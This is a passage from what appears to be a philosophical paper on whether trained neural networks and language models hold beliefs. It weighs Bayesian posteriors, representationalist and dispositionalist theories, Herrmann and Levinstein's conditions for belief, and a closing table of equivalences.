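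A posterior in a network's memory could meet part of this standard, because it has plausible content, changes with evidence, and influences outputs. But comparing a network's states with posteriors doesn't test whether the network can use the same representation in another attitude. For an agent in the Tiger problem, a relevant test would be whether the state that normally encodes "the tiger is on the left" could also specify a goal, such as getting the tiger to the left. The networks in these experiments have no goals of this kind.

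Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also distinguish storing a belief from having access to it. They would say that the driver in the closed-bridge example stored the belief but failed to retrieve it in time. The reward-only agents of Kuo and colleagues are similar, since most of them had information about the oracle bandit's winning arm in memory but didn't reliably choose that arm. A dispositionalist would say that such an agent only partly believes that arm 3 is the winner. A representationalist could say that it stores the information but can't use it. However, a representation that never influences any choice doesn't play the role of a belief, so the representationalist can't count every stored representation as one.

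They also think the mind keeps beliefs in separate fragments that can conflict. Yan and colleagues found a comparable split in their networks, which used one set of directions in the activations for familiar tasks and another for new ones. On this view, the split would not be a reason to deny that the network has beliefs.

### Does belief require minimality?

A network that fails the second direction of simulation distinguishes histories that the Bayesian agent treats as the same. This doesn't count against the claim that the network holds beliefs. Two people can both believe that a restaurant is good even though one remembers a fish soup and the other a birthday dinner, and either could forget the meal and keep the belief. If believers could store nothing beyond their conclusions, no human would have beliefs. Likewise, the extra information stored by the reward-only agents of Kuo and colleagues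 doesn't make their representation of the tiger's position any less like a belief.

The recorder is a harder case. It keeps every toss and works out the posterior only when it has to predict. It is like a juror who has memorized the transcript of a trial but hasn't yet thought about the verdict. The juror has all the evidence but seems to have no belief about the defendant's guilt. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum similarly hold that people literally believe what they have stored, but don't yet believe what they could infer from it. They think that reaction times can reveal the difference, because inference takes longer than retrieval.

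Dennett's zebra example supports the opposite answer. Most people would agree that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, though few have thought about it before being asked. It is natural to say they believed it all along. If we can believe something we could work out but haven't, the recorder may believe that its coin favors heads.

The two examples differ in how much work it takes to get from the stored information to the conclusion. The answer about zebras is immediate, but the juror may need days. For a coin, the recorder only has to count, so it is closer to the zebra example. In Feder and Urbanke's task with about 259 million possible codes, a recorder would have to weigh all of them at once to make an exact prediction, so it would be more like the juror.

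It seems better, then, to drop the minimality requirement and ask whether the posterior exists somewhere in the network as a state that the outputs depend on. Transformers like those of Yan and colleagues can meet this condition even though they fail two-way simulation. Their posterior may not count as a stored belief by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standard, since they can rebuild it from the earlier tokens at each step. One could call it a new judgment each time. The main remaining disagreement between the theories is whether such a judgment is a kind of belief or only the output of an inference, and measuring more activations wouldn't resolve it.

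### Conditions for belief in language models

Herrmann and Levinstein ask what an internal state of a language model would have to be like for it to be useful to call it a belief. They examine internal states because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes don't work well on language models. With people, one can pay for honest forecasts. Under the Brier rule, someone who gives a claim a probability of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Someone who thinks the claim is 80 percent likely earns 84 cents on average by reporting 0.8 and 80 cents by reporting 1. A language model can't receive the money and may not care about it.

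The coin networks trained directly on log loss, which also rewards honest forecasts, so their predictions are a fairly direct guide to whatever estimates they contain. Developers usually train chat models further on human ratings, which weakens this connection.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, and a state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the states to be mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer. Graded beliefs should score well under a rule such as Brier's. Accuracy is not enough by itself. Other researchers had trained probes, small models that read a property from the activations, to detect whether a sentence was true. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had apparently learned to detect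 something that was only correlated with truth in the original data.

Coherence requires the states to be consistent with one another, for example by obeying the laws of probability and staying the same when a claim is reworded. Uniformity requires the same method of reading the states to work across topics. Use requires the model to rely on the states in choosing its output, which researchers can test by changing the states and checking whether the output changes.

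Small networks trained on known tasks meet several of these conditions quite well. Their near-optimal loss suggests accuracy. When Mohammadpour and Franke shifted the belief direction, two predictions changed in matching ways, which is evidence of both use and coherence. The networks do worst on uniformity, because a method that reads the task vectors in Yan and colleagues' networks would miss what the same networks use for new tasks.

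These networks also provide evidence on how beliefs should change over time, a question that Herrmann and Levinstein leave open. The mixing weights in Yan and colleagues' small networks closely followed Bayes' rule. The evidence for large language models is much thinner, and the martingale failures that Falck and colleagues found count against Bayesian updating in those models.

### What each equivalence establishes

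The table assumes that each equivalence holds over the histories an experiment covers. The last column lists the theories under which that equivalence would be enough for belief.

| Equivalence | What it establishes | Theories that accept it as enough |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs | The network predicts or acts as a Bayesian agent would | Interpretationism, if the range of behavior is wide enough. Dispositionalism in part, since feelings and other responses are missing |
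| Same recoverable posterior | The network's predictions about all the futures tested fit one posterior | The same two theories, with better evidence that the predictions are coherent |
| The Bayesian agent simulates the network, with any map allowed | The network's memory determines the posterior. For exact predictors this follows from the outputs | No theory that didn't already accept the outputs |
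| The same simulation with a simple map, and the outputs change as expected when researchers change the mapped states | The network contains the posterior in usable form and relies on it | Representationalism, if the states are about the coin and the network stores them. It also meets much of Herrmann and Levinstein's standard |
| Two-way simulation | The network's states are the Bayesian agent's states under other names, with nothing extra | Representationalism, on the same conditions, though it doesn't require the absence of extra information |
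| Pylyshyn's strong equivalence | The network also runs the same algorithm on the same basic operations | Representationalism, on the same conditions. None of these theories requires this much |
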